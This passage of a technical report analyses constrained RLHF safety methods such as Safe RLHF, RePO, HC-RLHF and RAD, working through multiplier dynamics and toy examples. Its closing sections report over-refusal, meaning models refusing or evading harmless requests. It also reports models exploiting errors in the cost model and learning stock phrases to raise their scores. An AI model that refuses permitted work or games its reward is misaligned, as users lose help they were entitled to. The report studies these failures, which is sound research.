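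The moving average reduces noise but delays the multiplier's response. If the average covers four batches, the budget is zero, and the cost suddenly drops from a steady 2 to a steady −1, the next four averages are 1.25, 0.5, −0.25 and −1. The multiplier therefore keeps rising for two updates although the policy is already within budget. The policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the multiplier then falls for too long, and the cycle can repeat.

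An infeasible budget is worse because the multiplier grows without limit. In the earlier three-response example, no policy can have an average cost below −3, the cost of a refusal. With a budget of −3.5, the violation is therefore at least 0.5 even if the model refuses everything. Starting from 1 with α = 0.04, the multiplier passes 10 on the 47th update and 1,000 on the 53rd, since its growth is proportional to the square of its size. The additive rule would take 450 updates to reach 10. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates finite, but the reward's share of the loss shrinks towards zero.

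The same division makes some feasible budgets unreachable. However large the multiplier grows, the KL penalty never loses its weight relative to the cost, so in the example, with β = 1 for each score, the average cost can't fall below about −2.76. With a budget of −2.9, the multiplier would keep rising forever, even though a model that refuses 95% of the time and otherwise gives the useful answer would meet that budget. Capping the multiplier, as Safe RLHF-V does, stops the rise but still leaves the budget unmet.

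For a feasible budget, the right multiplier λ* is finite. Li and colleagues use the bound

λ* ≤ (2/ξ) · (R_max + β log(1/p_min)).

Here ξ is the margin by which some policy can beat the budget, R_max is the largest absolute score, and p_min is the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response. In the three-response example with a budget of zero, the bound is 3.4 and the true value is 0.357. The bound is of little use as a cap for real text because, if each token can have a probability as low as one in a million, β log(1/p_min) is about 690 for a 500-token response at β = 0.1.

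### Averages converge, but developers ship one model

Even with a sensible budget, the policy and the multiplier can keep circling the solution. Li and colleagues explain this with a game that in its simplest form has two numbers, x and y. One player changes x to raise the product xy, the other changes y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

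x_new = x + 0.1y and y_new = y − 0.1x.

Starting from (1, 0), the players circle the solution once in 63 steps and finish 1.37 away from it, farther than where they started. But the average of the 63 positions is only 0.06 from the solution.

The standard guarantees for primal-dual training concern such averages. For language models, the average is a mixture of all the checkpoints, with one picked at random to answer each prompt. The mixture can meet a budget by combining a checkpoint that exceeds it with one that is overcautious, even though a developer would want neither. Serving it also requires storing every checkpoint. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters leaves only one model to store, but a network's probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the averaged model. In practice, developers ship the last model or, like Dai and colleagues, choose a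 good checkpoint by hand. Choosing by hand avoids the worst part of a cycle but doesn't prevent the cycle.

The KL penalty damps the policy's movements, which makes real training less fragile than this game. Li and colleagues show that the damping can be too weak. In their toy problem, two responses have rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint limits the first response's probability to 0.3, its probability under the reference model, so the best policy is the reference model. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both policy and multiplier, standard updates never converged.

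Whether this failure occurs depends on the multiplier's step size and on which version of the policy its update uses. In a linear approximation near the solution, if both updates use the old values, the standard method spirals outwards when the step size is above about 0.24 and inwards when it is below. If the multiplier's update instead uses the new policy, the method is stable even at a step size of 0.6. Safe RLHF's moving average pushes towards instability because it reflects older versions of the policy.

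### Optimistic primal-dual training

To fix this, Li and colleagues propose reacting to a forecast of the next gradient. In its simplest form, an optimistic update replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which is what the next gradient will be if it changes again by as much as it just did. In the game above, this makes the players spiral inward instead of outward. After 63 steps, they are about 0.73 from the solution instead of 1.37.

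The full method keeps an actual policy and multiplier alongside a predicted pair. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by a step from the actual policy, using the last predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier by a step from the actual multiplier, using the violation of the last predicted policy.
3. Go back to the actual policy and update it, using the new predicted multiplier.
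4. Go back to the actual multiplier and update it, using the violation of the new predicted policy.

Each policy step maximises the Lagrangian minus an extra KL charge for moving away from the current actual policy. The multiplier steps are additive.

Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier converge to the solution. They measure error as the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one plus the squared error of the multiplier. This error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ρ^t, for some ρ below 1. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every limit by a positive margin, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least p_min. It also assumes sufficiently small steps and exact optimization over all possible policies.

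For neural networks, the result adds conditions on how smoothly the probabilities depend on the parameters and on the error of each update. The remaining error can be as large as 2/(1 − ρ) times the error term for a single step. If convergence is slow, ρ is close to 1 and small errors can add up to a large one, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for a model with billions of parameters.

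The experiment on language models tests a simpler algorithm. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with ordinary PPO updates and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round, and applied the 2g_t − g_(t−1) rule only to the logarithm of the multiplier. They chose large steps to destabilise the standard method. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.5, between 12 and 50 times Safe RLHF's, and the policy's was about five times Safe RLHF's. The optimistic version met the constraint with competitive reward, while the standard version ended less safe. The optimistic version also scored better on both reward and safety on test prompts, but those scores came from the same two models used in training. The result is good evidence that optimism tolerates badly chosen steps. It doesn't show whether optimism improves a run with ordinary steps, but that would be easy to test because the change to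 the code is so small.

### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

Another way to avoid oscillation is to stop updating the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from a group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(0, E[c(x, y)] − b),

with λ fixed and a KL penalty added in training. Unlike fixed weighting, this formula charges only for cost above the budget. A policy that is within budget gains nothing by becoming more cautious.

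The formula is an exact penalty, so a finite λ can give the same solution as the constraint. Suppose the problem is concave, and let F be the KL-penalised reward and λ* the correct multiplier. No policy has a higher value of F − λ* · (E[c] − b) than the constrained optimum, so exceeding the budget by v can raise F by at most λ*v. If the penalty weight is greater than λ*, any policy that exceeds the budget therefore scores lower than the constrained optimum. In the three-response example, where λ* is 0.357, penalty weights of 1 and 20 give the same policy, with an average cost of zero. A fixed weight of 1 on the whole cost pushed the average to −1.95. A penalty weight of 0.2 is too small and leaves the average at 1.09.

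Squaring the violation removes this property because the penalty for a tiny excess is then almost zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that such smooth penalties typically match the constraint only as their coefficient goes to infinity.

Exact penalties were first used in policy training on simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues proved that the penalty coefficient must be at least as large as the largest multiplier, which is unknown beforehand. They also proved that the worst-case error of their sampled updates grows in proportion to the coefficient. Their algorithm therefore raises the coefficient gradually up to a cap, although they found that one fixed value worked across tasks once they had standardised the advantages. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) used a coefficient of 5 because the largest multiplier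 was too hard to estimate.

### What "certifiable" covers

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* states in its main theorem that the best policy under the fixed penalty earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the budget by at most ε, provided that all rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε. The proof doesn't need concavity, but it assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative average reward, which the stated conditions don't ensure. If rewards can be negative, doubling the minimum λ to 2R_max/ε repairs the proof. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty.

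The costs in this method are probabilities between 0 and 1, and the experiments use λ = 20. If rewards ranged from −4 to 4, the corrected theorem would allow the average cost to exceed its limit by up to 0.4, so with a limit of 0.5 it could reach 0.9. The paper relies on tests of different values of λ rather than on the bound.

The certificate therefore covers only average cost, as measured by the learned cost model, for a policy that maximises the objective exactly. PPO is not guaranteed to find such a policy. The certificate does not cover individual responses or new attacks.

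A second guarantee applies to single responses. The system draws N candidates for a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward after the penalty. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen one exceeds the limit by at most ε. Discarding every candidate over the limit would enforce it exactly, without λ. On 80 prompts with ten candidates each, a human expert judged 73 of the chosen responses both safe and helpful, compared with 44 for Safe RLHF under the same selection rule.

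### What the experiments found

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* changes the cost model as well as the objective. The new cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses with safety labels but no rankings. The revised paper supports its earlier criticism of rankings with an example in which ten comparisons outweigh five labels, but Safe RLHF's loss counts the safety labels of both responses each time it compares them.

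The revised version tests the two changes separately. The table gives human judgments on the paper's own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
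| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, gave the same ranking on JailbreakBench. The fixed penalty helped with either cost model, but it helped much more with the new one.

Part of that interaction may come from the scale of the cost. A cost between 0 and 1 can exceed a limit of 0.5 by at most 0.5. If the adaptive runs kept the settings of Safe RLHF's first round, the multiplier would need about 190 updates at this maximum violation to rise from 1 to 20, the fixed penalty's weight from the start. A fair test would require retuning the multiplier's learning rate for the new scale.

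The baseline is also in doubt. In the paper's test on 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF data, Safe RLHF's cost model classified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and was 58% accurate overall. Dai and colleagues had measured accuracies between 85% and 96% on their own test data. A gap this large suggests that the two groups used different models or different zero points, and a misplaced zero point would handicap any method that relies on a budget.

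In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new model's answers to Safe RLHF's about 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. These margins are much smaller than those in the table.

### The constant that comes back

With a fixed penalty, someone has to choose λ again, which the adaptive multiplier was meant to avoid. In theory, the choice is easier than with fixed weighting because any value above λ* will do, but the experiments in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* don't support this. At λ = 30, every response was in the safe region, but many were much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10 during training, about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. The paper uses λ = 20, chosen by trial, and lists λ's dependence on the task as a limitation.

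An exact penalty should stop lowering the average cost once it meets the limit, so the damage at 30 needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that each batch applies either the full penalty weight or none, depending on whether its own average cost exceeds the limit. In the three-response example, holding the average cost at the limit with λ = 20 would require the penalty to be on in about one update out of 56, which is hard to achieve with noisy batches. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes a related bias that arises when an algorithm estimates both the violation and its gradient from samples. *CSPO* also warns that large coefficients can amplify noise and make a policy too cautious.

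The other possible explanation is the limit itself. The paper's table of settings lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, while its plots use 0.5. The minus sign is probably just notation. If it were literal, no probability could meet the limit, so the penalty would never switch off. The method would then be fixed weighting with a weight of 20, and raising the weight to 30 would make the model more cautious, which is what happened.

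Adaptive methods also have constants to set. Safe RLHF needs a starting multiplier, a learning rate and a moving-average length, and Dai and colleagues changed the first two between rounds. But training can correct a wrong starting multiplier if the budget is feasible, whereas a fixed penalty below λ* leaves the budget unmet however long training lasts. Standardising the scores makes one constant easier to reuse across tasks, and a later section describes how to compute the multiplier before training starts.

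## Limiting average harm or the harm of each response

Dai and colleagues first set out to maximise reward while keeping the cost c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. They then relax this to a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of every possible response. The average is easier to handle because the algorithm can estimate it from samples, just as it estimates the average reward. Du and colleagues note that many other papers relax the limit in the same way to make the problem feasible.

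Limiting the average cost only loosely controls how often the model gives harmful responses, which is what the budget was meant to control. If no response has a cost below −M, a budget of zero allows up to M/(M + h) of responses to have a harmful cost h. With M = 3 and h = 4, that share is 43%. If the cost model assigns its safest responses −6 instead of −3, the share rises to 60%, although the harmful responses are as harmful as before.

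### All prompts, each prompt or each response

A limit can apply to the average over all prompts and responses, to the average for each prompt, or to every response. The earlier three-response example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of the prompts are the risky one from that example, where the harmful answer costs +4, the useful answer −1 and the refusal −3. The other half are harmless requests whose answers all cost −2. With a budget of zero, the best policies treat the risky prompt as follows:

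| What the limit applies to | Multiplier | Harmful | Useful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | 0.073 | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| Average for each prompt | 0.357 | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| Every response | no finite value | 0% | 88% | 12% |

With a limit on the overall average, the harmless requests allow an average cost of +2 on the risky prompt, so the model gives the harmful answer most of the time. A separate limit for each prompt stops the harmless requests from offsetting the risky one. It still allows the model to give the harmful answer 26% of the time, because safe responses to the risky prompt can offset the harmful one.

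Papers often blur the difference between the two stricter limits. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes its constraints as "imposed on every prompt", but its definition requires every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less, which is a per-response constraint in this report's terminology.

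### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe responses offset unsafe ones. In their example, a model gives one response to each of two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero on average cost even though the response with a cost of +5 is unsafe.

Safety compensation can make a model more harmful when the cost model gives refusals lower costs. In the three-response example, with only the risky prompt, changing the refusal's cost from −3 to −6 lowers the multiplier from 0.357 to about 0.226. The harmful answer's share rises from 26% to 38%, although its own cost is unchanged, because each refusal now offsets one and a half harmful answers instead of three quarters of one. Real cost models can create the same effect, since the ranking term in their training loss spreads out the scores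 of safe responses.

To test whether safe responses offset unsafe ones during training, Peng and colleagues selected three sets of prompts. Alpaca-7B's average cost was above the limit on the first set, close to it on the second, and below it on the third. They trained on each set five times with different random seeds. Nearly half of the responses in the third set were unsafe, even though the set already met the limit. Safe RLHF did not improve safety there, whereas a method that penalised each unsafe response reduced their number. In the last steps of training, about a third of the responses in Safe RLHF's batches were still unsafe, compared with a few for the other method.

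### Rectified Policy Optimization

That other method is Rectified Policy Optimization, or RePO. It replaces each cost with its positive part, max(0, c), so unsafe responses keep their cost and safe ones count as zero. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E[max(0, c(x, y))].

Requiring E[max(0, c)] = 0 is the same as requiring every response to be safe, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also takes a positive part, but only after averaging the costs. In the example with costs of −10 and +5, its penalty is zero because the average is negative, while RePO's is 2.5 times λ.

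Penalizing only positive costs also removes the incentive to refuse, because it ignores differences in safety among safe responses. In the three-response example, a weight of 1 on the whole cost reduces harmful answers to 0.9% but raises refusals to 49.5%. The same weight on positive costs alone gives 4% harmful answers, 84% useful ones and 11% refusals. At a weight of 2, the harmful share is below 0.1%. As the weight grows without limit, the shares of the useful answer and the refusal approach the 88% and 12% in the table, the same split the reward alone would give them.

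Compared with the average-cost solution, the strict limit lowers the average reward from 1.95 to 1.76 and the full objective, which includes the KL penalty, from 1.81 to 1.03.

To apply this in PPO, Peng and colleagues split each batch by the sign of the cost. They could not take the positive part of the cost advantage, because a harmful response has a negative cost advantage when its cost is lower than expected. Responses with a cost of zero or less train the model on reward alone. For the rest, the algorithm uses Safe RLHF's combination of reward and cost, including the division by 1 + λ. It then adds the terms from both groups and divides by the batch size.

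The weight λ changes by

λ_new = min(λ + α · average of max(0, c), λ_max).

Suppose a batch has four responses with costs of −8, −2, +1 and +5. Their average is −1, so with a budget of zero this batch pushes Safe RLHF's multiplier down. RePO counts the negative costs as zero, which makes the average 1.5, and with α = 0.1 it raises its multiplier λ by 0.15. In the Alpaca-7B runs, λ started at 1 and was capped at 15, which it would reach after 94 such batches.

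RePO's λ can never fall, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. The standard guarantees for multipliers assume that some policy can get strictly below the limit. They don't apply here because the limit is zero and no policy can push an average of non-negative numbers below zero. In the three-response example, any finite λ leaves the harmful answer some probability, so λ has no correct value to converge to. The cap stops λ from growing indefinitely.

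The algorithm only approximates the formula. As in Safe RLHF, dividing by 1 + λ makes the penalty level off as λ grows. If we set aside the method's other scale factors, the harmful answer in the example would keep a probability of about 0.2% however large λ became. In addition, the cost advantage applies only to unsafe responses. If the expected cost for a prompt is +5, an unsafe response with a cost of +2 has a negative cost advantage. The cost part of the update therefore makes that response more likely, but does not reward safe responses to the same prompt for being safe. This matters most early in training, when many responses are unsafe.

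### RePO against Safe RLHF, with two judges

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with two released models that other groups had trained from Alpaca-7B: Beaver-v1, from the first round of Safe RLHF, and a model trained with SACPO, a DPO-based method. Safe RLHF's cost model scored responses to test prompts from the Peking University data. GPT-4o judged responses to about 500 prompts, most from other datasets.

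| Model | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Safe RLHF's row clearly shows compensation. Its average cost is 12.5 points below the budget of zero, yet the cost model rates more than 9% of its responses unsafe. RePO has fewer unsafe responses and a higher reward, as expected from a method that trains safe responses on reward alone.

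The cost model's scores are weak evidence here because RePO and Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model, both trained against it and could have learned to exploit its errors. SACPO trains on stored comparisons and never optimised this score. That may explain why Safe RLHF is ten points ahead of SACPO under the cost model but eight points behind it under GPT-4o.

The two columns of safety rates also differ in their prompts. The set judged by GPT-4o includes requests for hate speech, malicious instructions, and questions with misleading premises about physical safety. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on the added datasets because they doubted its accuracy on such different text. The gap between 96% and 72% therefore reflects both harder prompts and a different judge, and the results don't show how much each contributes. GPT-4o was also told to give higher scores when a response follows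 the user's instructions, so it may have marked some curt refusals as unsafe.

Both judges still rank RePO first. Its share of unsafe responses is 58% lower than Safe RLHF's according to the cost model and 43% lower according to GPT-4o. Results are similar on the smaller Llama3.2-3B, where GPT-4o rated 68.60% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 45.91% for Safe RLHF and 24.95% for SACPO. But SACPO's average cost there was +4.12, so it missed even the average limit, and its poor result is weak evidence about compensation.

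Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive part alone, but other parts of the training also differed. On Alpaca-7B, the two models came from different groups with different settings, and the comparison doesn't include the later Beaver-v3. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate for the policy was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and its reward term had a scale of 0.05 against 1 for the cost term. Some of the gain in safety may come from this heavier weight on cost. A controlled experiment would use the same scales and learning rates for both methods.

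### A more certain limit on the average

One way to tighten the constraint without limiting each response is to demand more certainty about the average. Training estimates the average cost from samples, so a model that seems to meet the budget may actually exceed it. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, sets some prompts aside to check this after training. It computes

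upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of held-out samples, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution. The method releases the model only if the upper bound is within the budget. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might fall back on the original model.

The experiments allow a 10% chance of error. If costs have a standard deviation of 8, a test on 4,000 prompts requires the measured average to be at least 0.16 below the budget. With 100 prompts, the margin is about 1.03.

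Training uses a wider margin to make the model likely to pass the test, requiring the average cost plus K standard deviations to stay within the budget. With the paper's coefficients and batches of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, so if the standard deviation is 8, training aims for an average cost about 4 points below the budget. Because the margin grows with the spread of the costs, it also discourages some offsetting of high-cost responses with low-cost ones.

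The method has at most a 10% probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the budget. This guarantee doesn't cover individual responses, so a model that scores −10 on two thirds of prompts and +5 on the rest could pass. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not be true of an attacker's prompts. Since the proof concerns the final test, a developer could run the same test on a model trained with ordinary Safe RLHF.

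In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would happen only about 4% of the time, so this result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch a bad model. In another experiment, with one run per budget, HC-RLHF met all five budgets (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

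On 100 test prompts with a Llama3.2-3B model, an OpenAI judge model preferred HC-RLHF's responses for harmlessness in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. Part of the safety gain probably comes from the stricter budget that the margin creates. Running Safe RLHF with a budget of about −4 would test this.

A larger problem is that HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from rankings, which don't define a zero point. The guarantee covers the average cost on this scale, so a developer can't use it to determine how many responses people would consider unsafe.

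### A limit on the distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose limiting the whole distribution of costs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the trained model's responses and compares them with the sorted costs of the reference model's responses. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any position, from the safest response to the worst, its cost distribution is stochastically smaller, meaning that for every threshold, the share of responses with costs above the threshold is no larger than for the reference model.

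RAD doesn't enforce this condition directly. Let Q(q) be the cost at position q in the sorted list, with q running from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest. The constraint is

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ.

It requires the weighted improvements over the reference model to add up to at least κ, where the weights w(q) determine which positions count most. Putting weight only on the top tenth targets the average harm of the worst 10% of responses, known as conditional value at risk.

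This formula counts positions where the trained model has become worse as zero, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the reference model's costs are −4, −2, 2 and 6, and the trained model's are −24, −22, 2 and 10. With equal weights, the improvements average 10 and satisfy κ = 10 even though the worst response has become worse, which is another case of safety compensation. Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the weighted cost falls by at least κ minus the weighted deterioration, which equals κ when no position gets worse. They report that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require this. Before RAD smooths the formula to make it differentiable, positions that have become worse provide no gradient. Putting the weight on the worst responses narrows the loophole, because improvements among the safest responses then no longer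 count.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with κ = 10 for RAD and a budget of −10 for Safe RLHF. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so the two requirements roughly match. The experiments used the cost model to measure the share of safe responses to BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' harmlessness on HarmBench, a public set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

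| Method | Safe, by cost model | HarmBench: wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst 10% only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, weights near the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

With equal weights, RAD does about as well as Safe RLHF, which makes sense because it then mainly limits average cost. The gains come from weights that emphasise the worst responses. The version that targets the worst 10% had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but more safe responses, so average cost was a poor guide to how often the model was unsafe. That version also had lower rewards than Safe RLHF, while the version with exponential weights had roughly the same rewards as Safe RLHF. The HarmBench margins are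 small given that the experiment used three seeds and the standard deviations of RAD's reported win rates range from about 6 to 11 points.

RAD pools the costs of all prompts before sorting them, so even a version that targets the worst 10% can leave one unusual kind of prompt with mostly harmful answers if the pooled tail improves enough. RAD's cost model also learned only from rankings, so the zero point that defines "safe" in these results is as uncertain as HC-RLHF's.

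### Are strict limits brittle or infeasible?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits average harm because, it argues, a limit on every sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". The concern is that a single wrong score can rule out a good response. For example, Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly scored some safe answers as unsafe, including one that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

Suppose the cost model in the three-response example wrongly gives the useful answer a cost of +0.5 instead of −1. Under an average limit of zero, the share of useful answers falls from 58% to 44%. Under a strict limit, it falls from 88% to zero, and the model always refuses. An average limit is less sensitive to this type of error because a small positive cost uses little of the budget.

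RePO's finite penalty is less sensitive to cost model errors than the strict limit it approximates. With a weight of 1 on positive costs, the misjudged useful answer keeps a 77% share, and the harmful answer gets only 6%. At a weight of 15, the useful answer's share drops to 0.4%. A higher cap on λ therefore makes training depend more on the cost model's accuracy near zero, and a cap that works with an accurate cost model may be far too high for a noisy one. Developers can also raise the limit slightly above zero so that borderline responses pass.

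Neither kind of limit helps when the cost model wrongly scores a harmful answer as safe. If the harmful answer in the example had a cost of −0.5, both limits would leave it at its unconstrained share of about 71%.

The strict problem may also be infeasible if a prompt has no response that the cost model scores as safe. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem has an exact solution if the reference model gives safe responses at least some fixed probability δ on every prompt. The best policy removes the unsafe responses and weights the rest by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). In the three-response example, this gives the 88% and 12% split.

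For a language model that can refuse, this assumption is fairly mild. Moving all of the probability onto safe responses that originally had a probability of 0.1% incurs a KL penalty of about 0.69 at β = 0.1, which is too small to prevent the shift. Sampling is a bigger obstacle, because a model that gives a safe response once in a thousand attempts will rarely produce one for PPO to reinforce. Training can reduce the probability of harmful responses but never to exactly zero, because a neural network gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

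## Refusal as a cheap way to meet a harm limit

Any language model that can refuse has a safe response to nearly every prompt. The theoretical guarantees of constrained training assume that some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit, and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced SACPO, defends this assumption on the grounds that a policy of refusing anything risky is easy to obtain. But training can also produce that policy, and the model may then over-refuse, meaning that it refuses requests it could have answered safely.

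### When a refusal scores higher than an answer

A refusal gets a higher penalised score r − λc than an answer when λ times the reduction in cost exceeds the loss in reward. The first two rows of the table use the risky prompt from the earlier three-response example. The other rows use invented scores for a harmless prompt, where a good answer normally has a cost of −2 and a refusal has a cost of −3.

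| Response that the refusal replaces | Reward lost | Cost saved | Refusing wins if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the risky prompt | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Safe, useful answer to the risky prompt | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Good answer to a harmless prompt | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same answer, if the cost model wrongly gives it +0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| The same answer, if the reward model barely marks down refusals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

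When both models score the harmless prompt sensibly, only a large multiplier makes refusing worthwhile. An error in either model greatly reduces the multiplier needed. For example, if the reward model scores a refusal only slightly lower than a helpful answer, a multiplier just above 0.5 is enough. Safe RLHF started its multiplier at 0.5 or 1.

Small differences in score can greatly change behaviour. Suppose the reference model refuses the harmless prompt 1% of the time. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and the reward model from the last row, the ideal policy refuses it about 60% of the time. RePO avoids this problem because it ignores differences in cost among safe responses.

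Refusing is also easy to learn. Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score on red-team prompts by replying with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognise harmful requests. In their training runs, the model's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data while its helpfulness scores still had room to grow. They expected such a model to be very hard to provoke and not very helpful. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also found that the safety of a model's final answers levelled off early in training.

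### Why the mix of training prompts matters

Training encourages a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones only if refusing the harmless ones lowers its score. A model that can't yet distinguish the risky prompt from a harmless look-alike treats both the same way. With λ = 1 and sensible scores, refusing gains 7 − 3 = 4 points over the harmful answer on the risky prompt and loses 3 − 1 = 2 points on the harmless one. Refusing both therefore gives a higher average score when more than a third of the prompts are risky. If all of them are risky, refusing never lowers the score, so training doesn't encourage the model to learn the difference.

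Bai, Jones and colleagues partly solved the problem of excessive refusal by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Dai and colleagues took most of their first-round prompts from public safety datasets but included some unrelated to safety. Their method, Safe RLHF, also counters refusal with a term that keeps the model good at imitating its earlier instruction data. Most of those instructions are ordinary requests with full answers, so a model that starts refusing everything does badly on this term. But the term's weight fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third, while the harm limit tightened from 0 to −3.

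### Anthropic's evasive assistants

Evasiveness was a problem before anyone applied cost budgets to language models. Bai, Jones and colleagues had workers pick the more harmful response in each pair, so the scoring model learned what to avoid but little about what a good response to a harmful request looks like. They wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". They proposed collecting data in which workers choose the best response instead of the worst.

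Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful prompts.

To solve this, the team stopped using human labels for harm. A helpful model answered a red-team prompt, criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles, and rewrote it. The team repeated this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. For the reinforcement learning stage, a language model compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principles. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train the scoring model.

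Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. Crowdworkers also rated it more harmless than the assistant trained on human harm labels. But the workers had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which probably lowered the older assistant's score. The comparison therefore used a different standard of harmlessness from the one the older assistant had learned.

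The experiment still helps narrow down the cause of evasiveness. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same set of about 1.28 million prompts, 53% of which were red-team prompts, so the difference between the assistants must come from the scoring model or from the starting model, which in the new method had already learned from the rewrites. A balanced set of prompts doesn't prevent evasive answers to sensitive questions if the scoring model rewards such answers.

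Removing the reward for one stock response can also lead a model to learn another. When trained for too long, the model added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to red-team prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) also used separate scores for different qualities. Dai and colleagues object that someone has to set the balance between the scores by hand, and they propose the adaptive multiplier as the solution. But the multiplier doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, because the comparison in the table is the same whether a person or an algorithm chooses λ.

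### What the constrained-training papers measured

Dai and colleagues do not report how often their models refuse harmless requests. Their evaluation prompts focus on harm, and refusing is often the right response to them, so a model that refused too many harmless requests could still score well.

The paper's definition of harm also makes over-refusal hard to recognise. "Controversial topics, politics" is one of the 14 harm categories, and GPT-4 is instructed to grade whether the assistant "skillfully avoids or neutrally handles" political controversy. Avoiding the question therefore counts as safe. In one of the paper's examples of progress, Beaver-v3 declines to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, a question that Beaver-v2 had answered and that a student preparing for a debate would have good reason to ask.

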